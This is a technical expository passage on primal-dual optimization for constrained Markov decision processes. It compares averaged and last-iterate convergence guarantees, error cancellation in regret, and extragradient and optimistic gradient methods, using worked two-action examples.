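The iterates can behave differently when the network cannot represent every policy. Suppose an agent acts twice, earns a reward of 1 if it chooses A at least once and utility $1/2$ for each B, and must use the same probability $p$ of choosing A both times. With a utility threshold of $1/2$, the Lagrangian is $2p-p^2+\lambda(1/2-p)$. The solution is still $p=1/2$ and $\lambda=1$, but $L$ now has curvature $-2$ in $p$, and near the solution the equations become $x'=-y-2x$ and $y'=x$. Both eigenvalues are $-1$, so the iterates approach the solution without oscillating. The restriction also lowers the reward, because an agent that could tell the two steps apart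 would choose A once and B once and earn 1 instead of $3/4$. If the reward instead requires A both times, the curvature is $+2$, which pushes the iterates away from the solution.

Curvature also makes the ratio of step sizes matter. If $L$ has curvature $-c$ in $p$, small oscillations decay at a rate of about $\eta_1c/2$ per step, provided $\eta_2<c$, and they vanish when $\eta_2\le\eta_1c^2/4$. A slower multiplier therefore helps in this case. An entropy bonus for the policy can supply the curvature, but in most problems it also moves the solution.

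Sampling noise pushes the iterates farther from the solution. If each player's gradient has independent error with variance $s^2$, the expected squared distance from the solution after a simultaneous step is $(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)+2\eta^2s^2$, so even a run that starts at the solution leaves it and begins to circle.

Ordinary momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, doesn't damp the oscillation either. Zhang and Yu prove that on bilinear games simultaneous updates with momentum never converge, and that alternating updates converge only if at least one player's momentum coefficient is negative. Gidel and colleagues compare negative momentum to friction because it subtracts part of the previous step, which reduces the oscillation.

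## What average and last-iterate guarantees promise

In the run that spirals outwards from $p=0.6$, the policy at step 63 has $p=0.637$, which is worse than the start. The average of the 63 policies before it is $p=0.4999$. This follows from the multiplier update. If no projection intervenes, the violations add up to the multiplier's total movement divided by $\eta$:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(b-V_u^{\pi_t}(\rho)\big)=\frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\eta T}.$$

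After one turn, $\lambda$ is almost back at 1, so the average violation is almost zero. The projection at $\lambda=0$ can only make the average violation smaller than the change in $\lambda$ implies. So if the multiplier stays bounded without hitting an upper limit, the average violation shrinks at least as fast as $1/T$, even if the policy never converges.

### Why averages converge

That identity covers only the constraint. The general argument also covers the reward, and it uses regret, which compares what a player earned with what the best fixed choice would have earned against the same opponent. Write the Lagrangian as a function of the occupancy measure $d$, so that it is linear in $d$ and in $\lambda$. After $T$ rounds the two regrets are

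$$R_\pi=\max_d\sum_t L(d,\lambda_t)-\sum_t L(d_t,\lambda_t),\qquad R_\lambda=\sum_t L(d_t,\lambda_t)-\min_\lambda\sum_t L(d_t,\lambda).$$

Adding them cancels the payoffs that the players actually received. Because $L$ is linear in each argument, a sum over rounds is $T$ times the value at the average, and therefore

$$\max_d L(d,\bar\lambda)-\min_\lambda L(\bar d,\lambda)=\frac{R_\pi+R_\lambda}{T}.$$

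The left side is the duality gap of the averages $\bar d$ and $\bar\lambda$, which is the total the players could gain if each deviated alone. It is never negative and is zero only at a saddle point. If both regrets are sublinear, meaning they grow more slowly than $T$, the gap goes to zero. In the two-action example with $\lambda$ between 0 and 2, the gap is $|\bar p-\tfrac12|+\tfrac12|\bar\lambda-1|$.

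Gradient steps do have sublinear regret. Let $g_t$ be the constraint surplus in round $t$. Projection never moves $\lambda_{t+1}$ farther from any allowed $\lambda$, so

$$(\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda)^2\le(\lambda_t-\lambda)^2-2\eta g_t(\lambda_t-\lambda)+\eta^2g_t^2.$$

Summing over rounds cancels all but the first and last squared distances, which leaves

$$\sum_t g_t(\lambda_t-\lambda)\le\frac{(\lambda_0-\lambda)^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_t g_t^2.$$

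The left side is the multiplier's regret against $\lambda$. With $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, both terms on the right are of order $\sqrt T$, so the regret per round falls as $1/\sqrt T$. The inequality holds for any sequence of policies, including one that cycles forever.

### The rate for natural policy gradient

This argument needs a regret bound in occupancy measures, but practical algorithms update the policy itself. Ding and colleagues (2022) proved a comparable result for their natural policy gradient primal-dual method (NPG-PD). An early version appeared in 2020, and the full paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

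Their main theorem assumes a softmax policy with one parameter per state-action pair, exact values and the Slater margin $\xi$. The run starts from the uniform policy and $\lambda=0$, with step sizes $\eta_1=2\ln|A|$ and $\eta_2=2(1-\gamma)/\sqrt T$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Then

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(V^\star-V_r^{\pi_t}(\rho)\big)\le\frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T},\qquad\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(b-V_u^{\pi_t}(\rho)\big)\Big]_+\le\frac{2/\xi+4\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T},$$

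where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions. For plain projected policy gradient, Ding and colleagues could only prove a rate of $T^{-1/4}$, with a constant that grows with both numbers and a starting policy that already earns at least $V^\star$.

The proof tracks the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the current one, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. Because the update multiplies probabilities by exponentiated advantages, each round's shortfall in reward plus $\lambda_t$ times utility equals the fall in this divergence, divided by $\eta_1$, plus a normalization term. The falls telescope to at most $\ln|A|/\eta_1$. The normalization term is bounded by the round's improvement in the same weighted sum, which would telescope too if $\lambda$ stood still, and the movement of $\lambda$ adds an error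 proportional to $\eta_2$. (Reward and utility taken separately may get worse from one round to the next.)

Adding the multiplier's regret bound then gives a bound on the average reward gap plus a weight times the average violation. To bound the two terms separately, Ding and colleagues average the occupancy measures, which yields the occupancy measure of a single policy whose values equal the averages. For a single policy, a weight of at least $2\lambda^\star$ prevents surplus reward from canceling out a violation in the sum.

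In the violation bound, the positive part stands outside the sum, so the theorem bounds the average of $T$ values but not any single value. In the two-action example, $\gamma=0$ and $\xi=1/2$, so for $T=10{,}000$ the bounds are 0.07 for reward and 0.06 for the violation, with step sizes of about 1.39 and 0.02. Within a few rounds the policy plays A almost always, and $\lambda$ then climbs by 0.01 per round. A's odds start to fall when $\lambda$ passes 1, but by then they are so large that the policy switches to B only when $\lambda$ is near 2, after about 200 rounds. It then plays B almost always for another 200 rounds while $\lambda$ falls back to 0. The run contains about 25 such cycles. The average of $p$ ends within about 0.01 of $1/2$, well inside the bound, while nearly every individual policy is off by almost $1/2$.

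Ding and colleagues also give a corollary on "zero constraint violation", which tightens the threshold by an amount on the order of the target accuracy so that the average violation is at most zero. The guarantee still covers only the average, and the example would oscillate in much the same way with a slightly tighter threshold.

### Four things called the average

Papers use the word "average" for four different objects, and the guarantee transfers to only three of them.

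| What one averages | What results | Are its reward and utility the average values? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Two numbers | Yes, by definition | Evaluation of each policy |
| Occupancy measures | One policy, usually random | Yes | Visit frequencies of each policy |
| Policies, one drawn per episode | A mixture policy | Yes, in expectation over the draw | Storage of all the policies |
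| Network weights | One network | Not in general | One running average |

The averaged occupancy measure corresponds to the policy

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_t d_t(s,a)}{\sum_t\sum_{a'}d_t(s,a')},$$

which weights each iterate's behaviour in state $s$ by how often that iterate visits $s$. In a large problem nobody has these frequencies in a table. One way round this is imitation. If the mixture policy generates the episodes and a network learns to predict the action from the state, a perfect fit on suitably discounted data reproduces $\bar\pi$. A real fit adds an error of its own.

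An agent following a mixture policy draws one policy and keeps it for the whole episode, and this affects the result. Take the patrol problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, with a base and two sites, and suppose that training spent equal time on three policies: stay at site 1, stay at site 2, and return to base at every opportunity. Over long episodes, the mixture spends one sixth of its time at the base, because only the third policy returns there and it spends half its time there. If the agent instead redraws its policy at every step, it leaves a site with probability $2/3$ each time and spends two fifths of its time at the base. Redrawing averages the policies' action probabilities in each state without weighting them by how often each policy visits that state, so the resulting values differ from the mixture's.

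Averaging network weights would require the fewest resources, but Moskovitz and colleagues call it ineffective for policies implemented as deep networks. The regret argument gives no reason to expect it to work, because value is linear in occupancy measures but not in weights. A policy with a single weight illustrates the problem. Let $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and raise the utility threshold to 0.8, so that the optimal policy is $p=0.2$. A cycling run might spend a fifth of its time at $\theta=5$ (almost always A) and the rest at $\theta=-5$ (almost always B). The average of $p$ is then about 0.20, but the average weight is $-3$, which gives $p\approx0.05$ and about a quarter of the attainable reward.

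Hidden layers add a further problem, because averaging the weights can change the policy even when all the iterates behave identically. Suppose $\theta$ is a product $uv$ of two weights. Setting $(u,v)$ to $(2,2)$ or $(-2,-2)$ gives $\theta=4$ and so the same policy, with $p\approx0.98$. The average of the two settings is $(0,0)$, which gives $\theta=0$ and $p=0.5$. Averaging over a short window is safer because the weights in it are close together, but a window much shorter than a cycle doesn't remove the oscillation.

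### Senses of last-iterate convergence

Claims of last-iterate convergence differ at least as much. Moskovitz and colleagues define it through the iterates, so that the current occupancy measure and multiplier must together converge to a saddle point. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, define it through the values of the current policy:

$$V^\star-V_r^{\pi_t}(\rho)\to0\quad\text{and}\quad\big[b-V_u^{\pi_t}(\rho)\big]_+\to0.$$

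Convergence of the iterates implies convergence of the values, because the values are continuous in the occupancy measure. When a problem has several optimal policies, the values can converge while the iterates keep moving among those policies. Defining convergence through the values also places no condition on the multiplier. Someone who wants to deploy the current policy needs the values to converge. Convergence of the multiplier alone does not guarantee this, because a best response can keep switching between A and B while $\lambda$ converges to 1.

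Many theorems show convergence only to a neighbourhood of a solution. For example, Müller and colleagues (2024) bound the error for a regularized Lagrangian by one term that shrinks geometrically with the number of rounds and others that depend on the settings and don't shrink with more rounds. To bring the final error down to $\varepsilon$, they choose a step size proportional to $\varepsilon^6$ and a regularization strength proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, and run for a number of rounds of order $\varepsilon^{-10}$. Halving the error then takes a fresh run with new settings and about 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times as many for the average in NPG-PD. These are upper bounds, and the number of rounds actually needed may be much lower.

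Other results are purely asymptotic, meaning they guarantee that the iterates converge but not how fast. Moskovitz and colleagues prove this for a general form of optimistic mirror descent, a family of gradient methods that forecast the next gradient. They also prove a geometric rate for strongly monotone problems, which roughly means problems where curvature pulls the iterates inwards from every direction. An unregularized CMDP has no such curvature in its occupancy measure or its multiplier, so only the asymptotic guarantee applies.

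Best-iterate convergence is weaker still. It requires only that the smallest error so far goes to zero, and it depends heavily on how one measures error. The spiralling run from $p=0.6$ passes $p=0.497$ at step 16, which is an almost perfect policy judged by its values, but the run's closest iterate to the saddle point is the one it started from. A developer who can evaluate every checkpoint could keep the one from step 16. That works only if the policy passes through good intermediate policies as it moves between extremes, and in the patrol runs of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues it jumps from one extreme to the other.

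### Error cancellation

Suppose a policy alternates between $p=1$ and $p=0$. In odd rounds it earns a reward of 1 and violates the constraint by $1/2$. In even rounds it earns no reward and has $1/2$ more utility than the constraint requires. Over any even number of rounds, its average reward is the optimal $1/2$ and its average violation is zero, even though it violates the constraint in every odd round.

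Efroni and colleagues drew attention to this effect, called error cancellation, in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020), which studied agents that learn an unknown CMDP while acting in it. The 2020 paper's linear-programming algorithms had sublinear regret without cancellation, but its dual and primal-dual algorithms had it only with cancellation, according to *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023). Efroni and colleagues left open whether a Lagrangian method could do better.

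The distinction is between two ways of adding up errors over $K$ episodes:

| | Weak regret | Strong regret |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | $\sum_k\big(V^\star-V_r^{\pi_k}\big)$ | $\sum_k\big[V^\star-V_r^{\pi_k}\big]_+$ |
| Constraint | $\sum_k\big(b-V_u^{\pi_k}\big)$ | $\sum_k\big[b-V_u^{\pi_k}\big]_+$ |

For the alternating policy, both weak regrets are zero and both strong regrets are $K/4$. In the 10,000-round NPG-PD run, the weak constraint regret stays below roughly 100, while the strong constraint regret is about 2,500 and keeps growing linearly with the number of rounds. The gap exists because the iterates oscillate, so a sharper analysis could not remove it.

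If the strong constraint regret is at most $CK^\alpha$ with $\alpha<1$, at most $CK^\alpha/\varepsilon$ episodes can have a violation of $\varepsilon$ or more, so the share of such episodes goes to zero as $K$ grows. A single policy drawn at random from a long run then probably violates the constraint by less than $\varepsilon$, which a weak regret bound doesn't ensure. Last-iterate convergence of the values is stronger still. It implies sublinear strong regret, but the converse fails. For example, an algorithm that plays "always A" in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and $p=1/2$ otherwise, has a strong constraint regret of only about $\tfrac12\log_2K$ but never converges.

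Müller and colleagues (2024) consider a relaxation that counts only positive constraint violations but lets reward errors cancel, since an agent might be allowed to make up for a poor episode with an unusually good one. They find that it doesn't improve their bounds. There is a simple reason why it can't buy much. Surplus reward never exceeds $\lambda^\star$ times the violation, so with one constraint

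$$\text{strong reward regret}\;\le\;\text{weak reward regret}+\lambda^\star\times\text{strong constraint regret}.$$

An algorithm that meets the relaxed standard therefore meets the full one too, at the slower of its two rates.

Both Müller papers answer the question that Efroni and colleagues left open. The 2023 algorithm is a dual method with strong regret of order $\sqrt K$, but it must be given a strictly feasible policy and that policy's margin in advance, and it has to solve a harder problem than an ordinary MDP in each episode. The 2024 algorithm is primal-dual, takes as little computation per episode as the standard scheme, and needs no such policy. Its strong regret is of order $K^{13/14}$, or about $K^{0.93}$, which is barely sublinear. The bound on the share of unsafe episodes falls as $K^{-1/14}$, so halving it takes $2^{14}$, or 16,384, times as many episodes, compared with 4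 times as many under $\sqrt K$ regret.

Neither algorithm is safe in every episode. An agent with no prior knowledge of a CMDP can't identify an unsafe action without trying it, so some violations are unavoidable without further assumptions.

### The strong-regret experiments

To see whether cancellation matters in practice, Müller and colleagues (2024) compared the vanilla primal-dual scheme with their regularized version on a randomly generated CMDP with 5 states, 5 actions and episodes of 5 steps. The agents didn't know the transitions. They set the utility to 1 minus the reward, plus Gaussian noise scaled by 0.1, because if reward and utility were independent random functions, the constraint would be easy to satisfy and little would oscillate. Each run lasted 4,000 episodes. They tried six hyperparameter settings per scheme: six step sizes between 0.05 and 0.2 for the vanilla scheme,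 and three step sizes with each of two regularization strengths (0.01 and 0.02) for the regularized one. The plots show the setting with the best strong regret, averaged over five runs.

The vanilla scheme kept moving in and out of constraint violation until the end. The regularized scheme's oscillations died down, and it had lower strong regret for both reward and constraint. The vanilla scheme had lower weak regret, so someone who looked only at that measure would have picked the algorithm that kept violating the constraint. A comparison of dual algorithms gave the same result.

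The experimenters concede that the vanilla scheme's strong-regret curves can look sublinear over 4,000 episodes, but they infer linear growth from the persistent oscillation. They also found that a larger step size made the vanilla scheme oscillate faster without changing the size of the swings, which matches the circular orbits of the two-action example with equal step sizes.

The experiment supports regularization as a method more than it supports the theorem. For 4,000 episodes, the theorem prescribes a regularization strength of $4000^{-1/7}\approx0.31$, at least 15 times what the experiment used, and a step size below 0.001. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit takes many episodes to appear with the theoretical settings. They present one small environment in detail. They say that other seeds and sizes also produced oscillations, but results from a 5-state table are little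 evidence about neural networks.

### When an average is enough

Average guarantees are still useful when training takes place in a simulator, because violations along the way harm nobody and the developer can deliver a mixture policy at the end. Storage is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because the mixture needs only a few checkpoints. Once the developer has estimated the reward and utility of each checkpoint, they can find the best mixing weights by solving a small linear program. With one constraint, some optimal solution uses at most two checkpoints (with $m$ constraints, at most $m+1$), and it does at least as well as the uniform mixture over all the checkpoints in the program. In the example, the optimal mixture chooses between "always A" and "always B" with a fair coin toss.

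In a one-step episode, tossing a coin to choose between the two extremes produces the same outcomes as $p=1/2$, since both play A half the time at random. A CMDP therefore doesn't distinguish between them. The difference between a good policy and an oscillating one appears only over many episodes. Over 100 episodes, $p=1/2$ typically plays A between 40 and 60 times, whereas the NPG-PD run may play it 100 times in a row. This hardly matters if the constraint is a monthly energy budget and a month contains thousands of episodes. It does matter when later episodes can't offset a violation. Müller and colleagues (2024) give the example of a car, where driving too cautiously on the next lap doesn't make up for a crash on this one.

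In longer episodes, the mixture and the optimal policy behave differently. In the patrol example, the mixture may spend a whole episode at one site, whereas the optimal policy splits each episode between the two sites.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues go further and deliver the time average itself. They add the multiplier to the state and train a policy $\pi(s,\lambda)$ to maximize the Lagrangian for every $\lambda$ in a range. The agent updates the multiplier only during deployment: it acts for a fixed number of steps, compares the utility it collected with the threshold, adjusts $\lambda$ and continues. The policy switches behavior when the deficit recorded in $\lambda$ becomes too large.

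Their theorem concerns long-run averages per step. It assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists, that the per-step surplus never exceeds $B$ in absolute value, and that each period gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's value. The time average then satisfies the constraint with probability one, and the expected average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum. With a single constraint, the reward bound follows from the regret inequality above. Because $\pi(\cdot,\lambda_k)$ maximizes the Lagrangian, its reward plus $\lambda_kg_k$ is at least $V^\star$, and the inequality with $\lambda=\lambda_0=0$ bounds the average of $\lambda_kg_k$ by $\eta B^2/2$. In the two-action example, $B=1/2$, so with a step size of 0.1 the expected average reward is at most 0.0125 below the optimum.

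On that example, the method plays A about 20 times while $\lambda$ rises to 1, then alternates between A and B. This sequence is the standard case of linear strong regret described above. If the requirement is that A make up at most half of all actions in the long run, the sequence is an excellent solution, and it keeps the share of A steadier than tossing a coin would.

More generally, the utility shortfall over any stretch of periods is at most the rise in $\lambda$ divided by the step size $\eta$. A larger step size therefore shortens the stretches with a shortfall, but it also loosens the bound on lost reward.

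Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran both their method and an ordinary primal-dual scheme on the patrol problem. Neither settled on the optimal policy, but both met the requirements on average. The primal-dual scheme responded much more slowly. Its multiplier for site 1 passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but its policy only switched at about 390,000 because it had to relearn its response. Their augmented policy already contained both responses and switched at once.

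They then tested their method on a larger task, in which an agent moves around a square and has to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs, of 200,000 steps each, met every requirement. The task had no reward to maximize, so the runs test only the feasibility half of the theorem. They are good evidence for that half, though the requirements take up only half of the agent's time.

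Other methods put the record of past costs directly into the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) tracks cumulative constraint information and adjusts the reward at each step by the change in a penalty function. These changes telescope, which helps bound both regret and violation, and each change stays bounded. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues (2022) keeps a similar record but sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent has violated the constraint. It aims to satisfy the constraint almost surely, so a good episode cannot offset a bad one.

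## Extragradient and optimistic steps

Deploying the current policy rather than an average requires an update that moves towards the saddle point instead of around it. Simultaneous gradient descent-ascent (GDA) spirals outwards because each step follows the gradient at its starting point, even though the right direction changes during the step. Extragradient and the optimistic gradient correct for this change with little extra computation. Both approximate the proximal point method, which uses the gradient at the end of the step but usually takes too much computation to be practical.

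### The implicit step

Let $z=(x,y)$ hold the errors of the policy and the multiplier, and let $G(z)$ be the direction in which the two players' gradients point. In the two-action example, $G(z)=(-y,x)$. GDA moves from $z_t$ to $z_t+\eta G(z_t)$. The proximal point method uses the gradient at the point where the step ends:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t+\eta\,G(z_{t+1}).$$

The step is implicit because the unknown $z_{t+1}$ appears on both sides. In the example, finding it means solving two linear equations, and the solution is the next GDA iterate divided by $1+\eta^2$. GDA multiplies the distance to the solution by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, so the proximal step multiplies it by $1/\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, or 0.9950 at $\eta=0.1$. At this rate the distance halves in 139 steps, the same number GDA takes to double it.

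A proximal step reverses the geometry of a GDA step. It is tangent to the circle through its endpoint, so it starts outside that circle.

The same argument covers any game in which $G$ has no component pointing away from a solution $z^\star$, which is the case when the payoff is concave for the player who maximizes it and convex for the player who minimizes it. If we write the step backwards, as $z_t=z_{t+1}-\eta G(z_{t+1})$, and expand the square, we get

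$$\|z_t-z^\star\|^2\ge\|z_{t+1}-z^\star\|^2+\eta^2\|G(z_{t+1})\|^2.$$

Every step therefore reduces the distance, however large $\eta$ is.

The step is hard to compute. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, write it as the saddle point of the original payoff with a quadratic penalty on each player's movement. In a constrained MDP, finding that saddle point means solving a new constrained problem at every iteration. Extragradient and the optimistic gradient method avoid this by replacing the unknown gradient with an estimate.

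### Two guesses at the next gradient

Extragradient, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, takes a trial GDA step and measures the gradient there. It then returns to the starting point and applies that gradient:

$$\hat z=z_t+\eta\,G(z_t),\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t+\eta\,G(\hat z).$$

In the run that starts at $p=0.6$ and $\lambda=1$ with $\eta=0.1$, the trial step leaves $p$ at 0.6 and raises $\lambda$ to 1.01. Action B is slightly better at that multiplier, so the actual step lowers $p$ to 0.599 and raises $\lambda$ to 1.01. A GDA step would have left $p$ at 0.6. In general, the new errors are $x_{t+1}=(1-\eta^2)x_t-\eta y_t$ and $y_{t+1}=(1-\eta^2)y_t+\eta x_t$, so each step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)^2+\eta^2}=\sqrt{1-\eta^2+\eta^4}$.

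The optimistic gradient saves the second gradient evaluation. Popov proposed it in 1980, and Daskalakis and colleagues rediscovered it in 2018 for generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce data that a second network can't tell from real data. The update is

$$z_{t+1}=z_t+2\eta\,G(z_t)-\eta\,G(z_{t-1}).$$

The optimistic gradient method forecasts the next gradient as $G(z_t) + (G(z_t)-G(z_{t-1}))$, assuming that the gradient will change by as much as it did last time. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Method for Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel, 2022) also calls the method past extragradient. Extragradient's trial points follow exactly the optimistic update if each trial step reuses the gradient from the previous trial point and there is no projection.

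The growth factor is easiest to find with complex numbers. With $w=x+iy$, GDA multiplies $w$ by $1+i\eta$ at each step, and the optimistic update becomes $w_{t+1}=(1+2i\eta)w_t-i\eta w_{t-1}$. A solution of the form $\mu^t$ must satisfy

$$\mu^2-(1+2i\eta)\mu+i\eta=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu=\frac{1\pm\sqrt{1-4\eta^2}}{2}+i\eta.$$

At $\eta=0.1$ the two roots have magnitudes 0.9949 and 0.1005. The second root's contribution dies out within a few steps, so the first determines the convergence rate. Its magnitude reaches 1 at $\eta=1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$. Anagnostides and Penna (2020), in *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games*, proved that this step-size limit is exact.

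| Method | Factor per step | At $\eta=0.1$ | Converges for | Best factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ | 1.0050 | no $\eta$ | none |
| Proximal point | $1/\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ | 0.9950 | every $\eta$ | approaches 0 as $\eta$ grows |
| Extragradient | $\sqrt{1-\eta^2+\eta^4}$ | 0.9950 | $\eta<1$ | 0.866 at $\eta\approx0.71$ |
| Optimistic | $\sqrt{(1+\sqrt{1-4\eta^2})/2}$ for $\eta\le1/2$ | 0.9949 | $\eta<0.577$ | 0.707 at $\eta=1/2$ |

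After 63 steps, or about one turn, all three convergent methods have reduced $p$ from 0.6 to 0.573, while GDA has increased it to 0.637. Extragradient needs two gradients per step, so it takes about 280 gradient evaluations to halve the distance, compared with about 137 for the optimistic method.

(Convergence on this game is weaker evidence than it looks. Anagnostides and Penna point out that the optimistic method's stability depends only on $\eta^2$, so it also converges with a negative learning rate. In the example, the policy would then be following its gradient downhill and the multiplier uphill. A pure rotation has the same centre in either direction.)

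### Why subtracting the old gradient helps

The optimistic step adds a correction, $\eta\,(G(z_t)-G(z_{t-1}))$, to the GDA step, $\eta G(z_t)$. The correction is proportional to the change in the direction of travel since the last step, and on a circular path this change points to the centre. The direction turns by an angle of about $\eta$ per step, so the correction moves the iterate inwards by about $\eta^2$ times its distance from the centre. GDA's outward drift is half that. At $\eta=0.1$, the drift is 0.5% of the distance per step and the correction is 1%, which leaves a net inward movement of 0.5%.

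The multiplier now moves by the current violation plus the latest change in the violation. As the policy returns to the threshold, the violation shrinks, so $\lambda$ rises more slowly and turns around slightly before the violation reaches zero. The policy likewise responds to where $\lambda$ is heading. Both adjustments shorten the lag that keeps the cycle going.

The pull is of second order in the step size, so small steps weaken it. Over a full turn the distance shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-\pi\eta}$, a reduction of 27% at $\eta=0.1$ but only 3% at $\eta=0.01$. In the high-resolution equations of Chavdarova and colleagues, extragradient in the example becomes

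$$\tfrac{\eta}{2}z''+z'=Mz-\eta z.$$

The term $-\eta z$ is the inward pull, and it vanishes along with $\eta$.

Unequal step sizes make this worse. The product of the two step sizes determines the behaviour, as it does for GDA, so a policy step of 0.1 with a multiplier step of 0.001 acts like $\eta=0.01$ for both. Halving the distance then takes about 13,900 steps. A developer who adds optimism to a primal-dual scheme but keeps its very small multiplier step will probably see little improvement within a normal training run.

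### Several constraints

With several constraints, each coupled pair of directions has its own strength $\sigma$, and $\eta\sigma$ replaces $\eta$ in the formulas. The strongest coupling limits the step size, and at that step size the pair with the weakest coupling converges slowest. For square, invertible coupling matrices, Mokhtari and colleagues prove that both methods reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ in $O(\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon))$ steps, where $\kappa=\sigma_{\max}^2/\sigma_{\min}^2$ is the condition number. This is called linear convergence, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

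The optimistic method converges slowly when two constraints are nearly identical. Suppose two utilities, seen as directions in the space of occupancy measures, differ by an angle of about 11 degrees. The stronger coupling is then about 10 times the weaker one, so $\kappa$ is about 100. Even with the best step size for the stronger coupling, the method takes about 550 steps to halve the error in the weaker direction.

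Exact duplicate constraints do not cause this problem. De Montbrun and Renault extended the analysis to every matrix, including rectangular and singular ones, and found that the rate depends only on the smallest positive coupling. When there are many equilibria, the method converges to the one nearest the starting point. With two copies of one constraint, the sum of their multipliers therefore converges to the correct value, and the difference between them does not change.

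### Limits on the policy and the multiplier

The unlimited game also oversimplifies CMDPs. If the occupancy measure could be any table of numbers, most CMDPs would have no saddle point, because the policy player could make the combined reward arbitrarily large unless reward and weighted utility cancelled in every entry. Restricting the table to the polytope of valid occupancy measures prevents this, so the theorems that matter for CMDPs have to include projection.

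Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, proved that the projected optimistic gradient still converges linearly in bilinear games when both players' sets are polytopes. An occupancy polytope and an interval for $\lambda$ meet this condition. The theorem requires $\eta\le1/(8L)$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $G$, so $\eta$ can be at most 0.125 in the example.

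Their proof rests on a condition called saddle-point metric subregularity. For every $z$ that isn't a solution, with $z^\star$ as the nearest solution,

$$\max_{z'}\frac{\langle G(z),\,z'-z\rangle}{\|z'-z\|}\ge\nu\,\|z-z^\star\|.$$

In other words, away from equilibrium, some permitted move improves the players' payoffs at a rate of at least $\nu$ times the distance to the solution. This holds for bilinear games on polytopes because the numerator's largest value is the duality gap, which is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of $z$, one for each corner. The gap is therefore piecewise linear, and since it is zero only at the solutions, it rises from them with at least some positive slope. Dividing that slope by the diameter of the set gives a valid $\nu$. Each step then reduces a slightly modified squared distance by a fraction of order $\eta^2\nu^2$.

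Linear rates for games of this kind were known before the result for the optimistic gradient. *Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles* (2023) credits Tseng (1995) and Gilpin and colleagues (2012), who used closely related error bounds.

However, $\nu$ depends on the problem and can be tiny. Suppose the example has a third action C with reward 0.499 and utility 1/2. At $\lambda=1$ its combined reward is 0.999, against 1 for the other two, so the solution never uses C, but each gradient step lowers its probability only slightly. If the policy starts with a probability of 0.3 on C and $\lambda$ stays near 1, projected steps with $\eta=0.1$ take about 4,500 rounds to remove it. The delay is harmless in this case, because using C with probability 0.3 lowers the reward by only 0.0003. A small $\nu$ can therefore mean slow convergence of the policy without much loss in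 value.

One way to deal with such constants is smoothed analysis, which adds small random perturbations to the problem instead of assuming the worst payoffs. *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) uses it to seek convergence rates that don't depend on a condition number, for the optimistic gradient method and related ones.

In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) add a forecast of the next payoff to the accumulated-payoff rules that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied. Their result covers multiplicative updates, which include the natural policy gradient. Harmonic games include every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. Under a mild regularity condition, the divergence from equilibrium in a harmonic game after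 $t$ steps is at most a constant times $e^{-\gamma\eta^2t}$, where $\gamma$ again depends on the game. An extragradient version has the same kind of guarantee.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues repeat the tangent argument with a different energy, the convex function of accumulated payoffs that continuous-time play conserves. An explicit step follows the tangent at its start, so it can't lower a convex function, while an implicit step follows the tangent at its end, so it can't raise one. They then show that the optimistic and extragradient steps stay close enough to the implicit step to decrease the energy too. They also prove that the version without a forecast moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate in games whose payoffs are sums of two-player interactions.

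The two-action example with $\lambda$ between 0 and 2 is matching pennies, so this theorem covers it. The theorem doesn't cover most CMDPs, even in occupancy form, because their solutions use a single action in nearly every state. Lazarsfeld and colleagues describe two other results from 2026 that narrow the gap. Fasoulakis and colleagues obtained a linear rate for an extragradient form of multiplicative weights in two-player zero-sum games, and Orabona proved that the optimistic form converges for general convex-concave problems, but without a rate.

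### Why the last iterate lags behind the average

The averaged iterates of both methods converge at a rate of $1/T$ in every smooth convex-concave game, without depending on a constant like $\nu$. *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) proves this by treating each method as a proximal point step with a small error.

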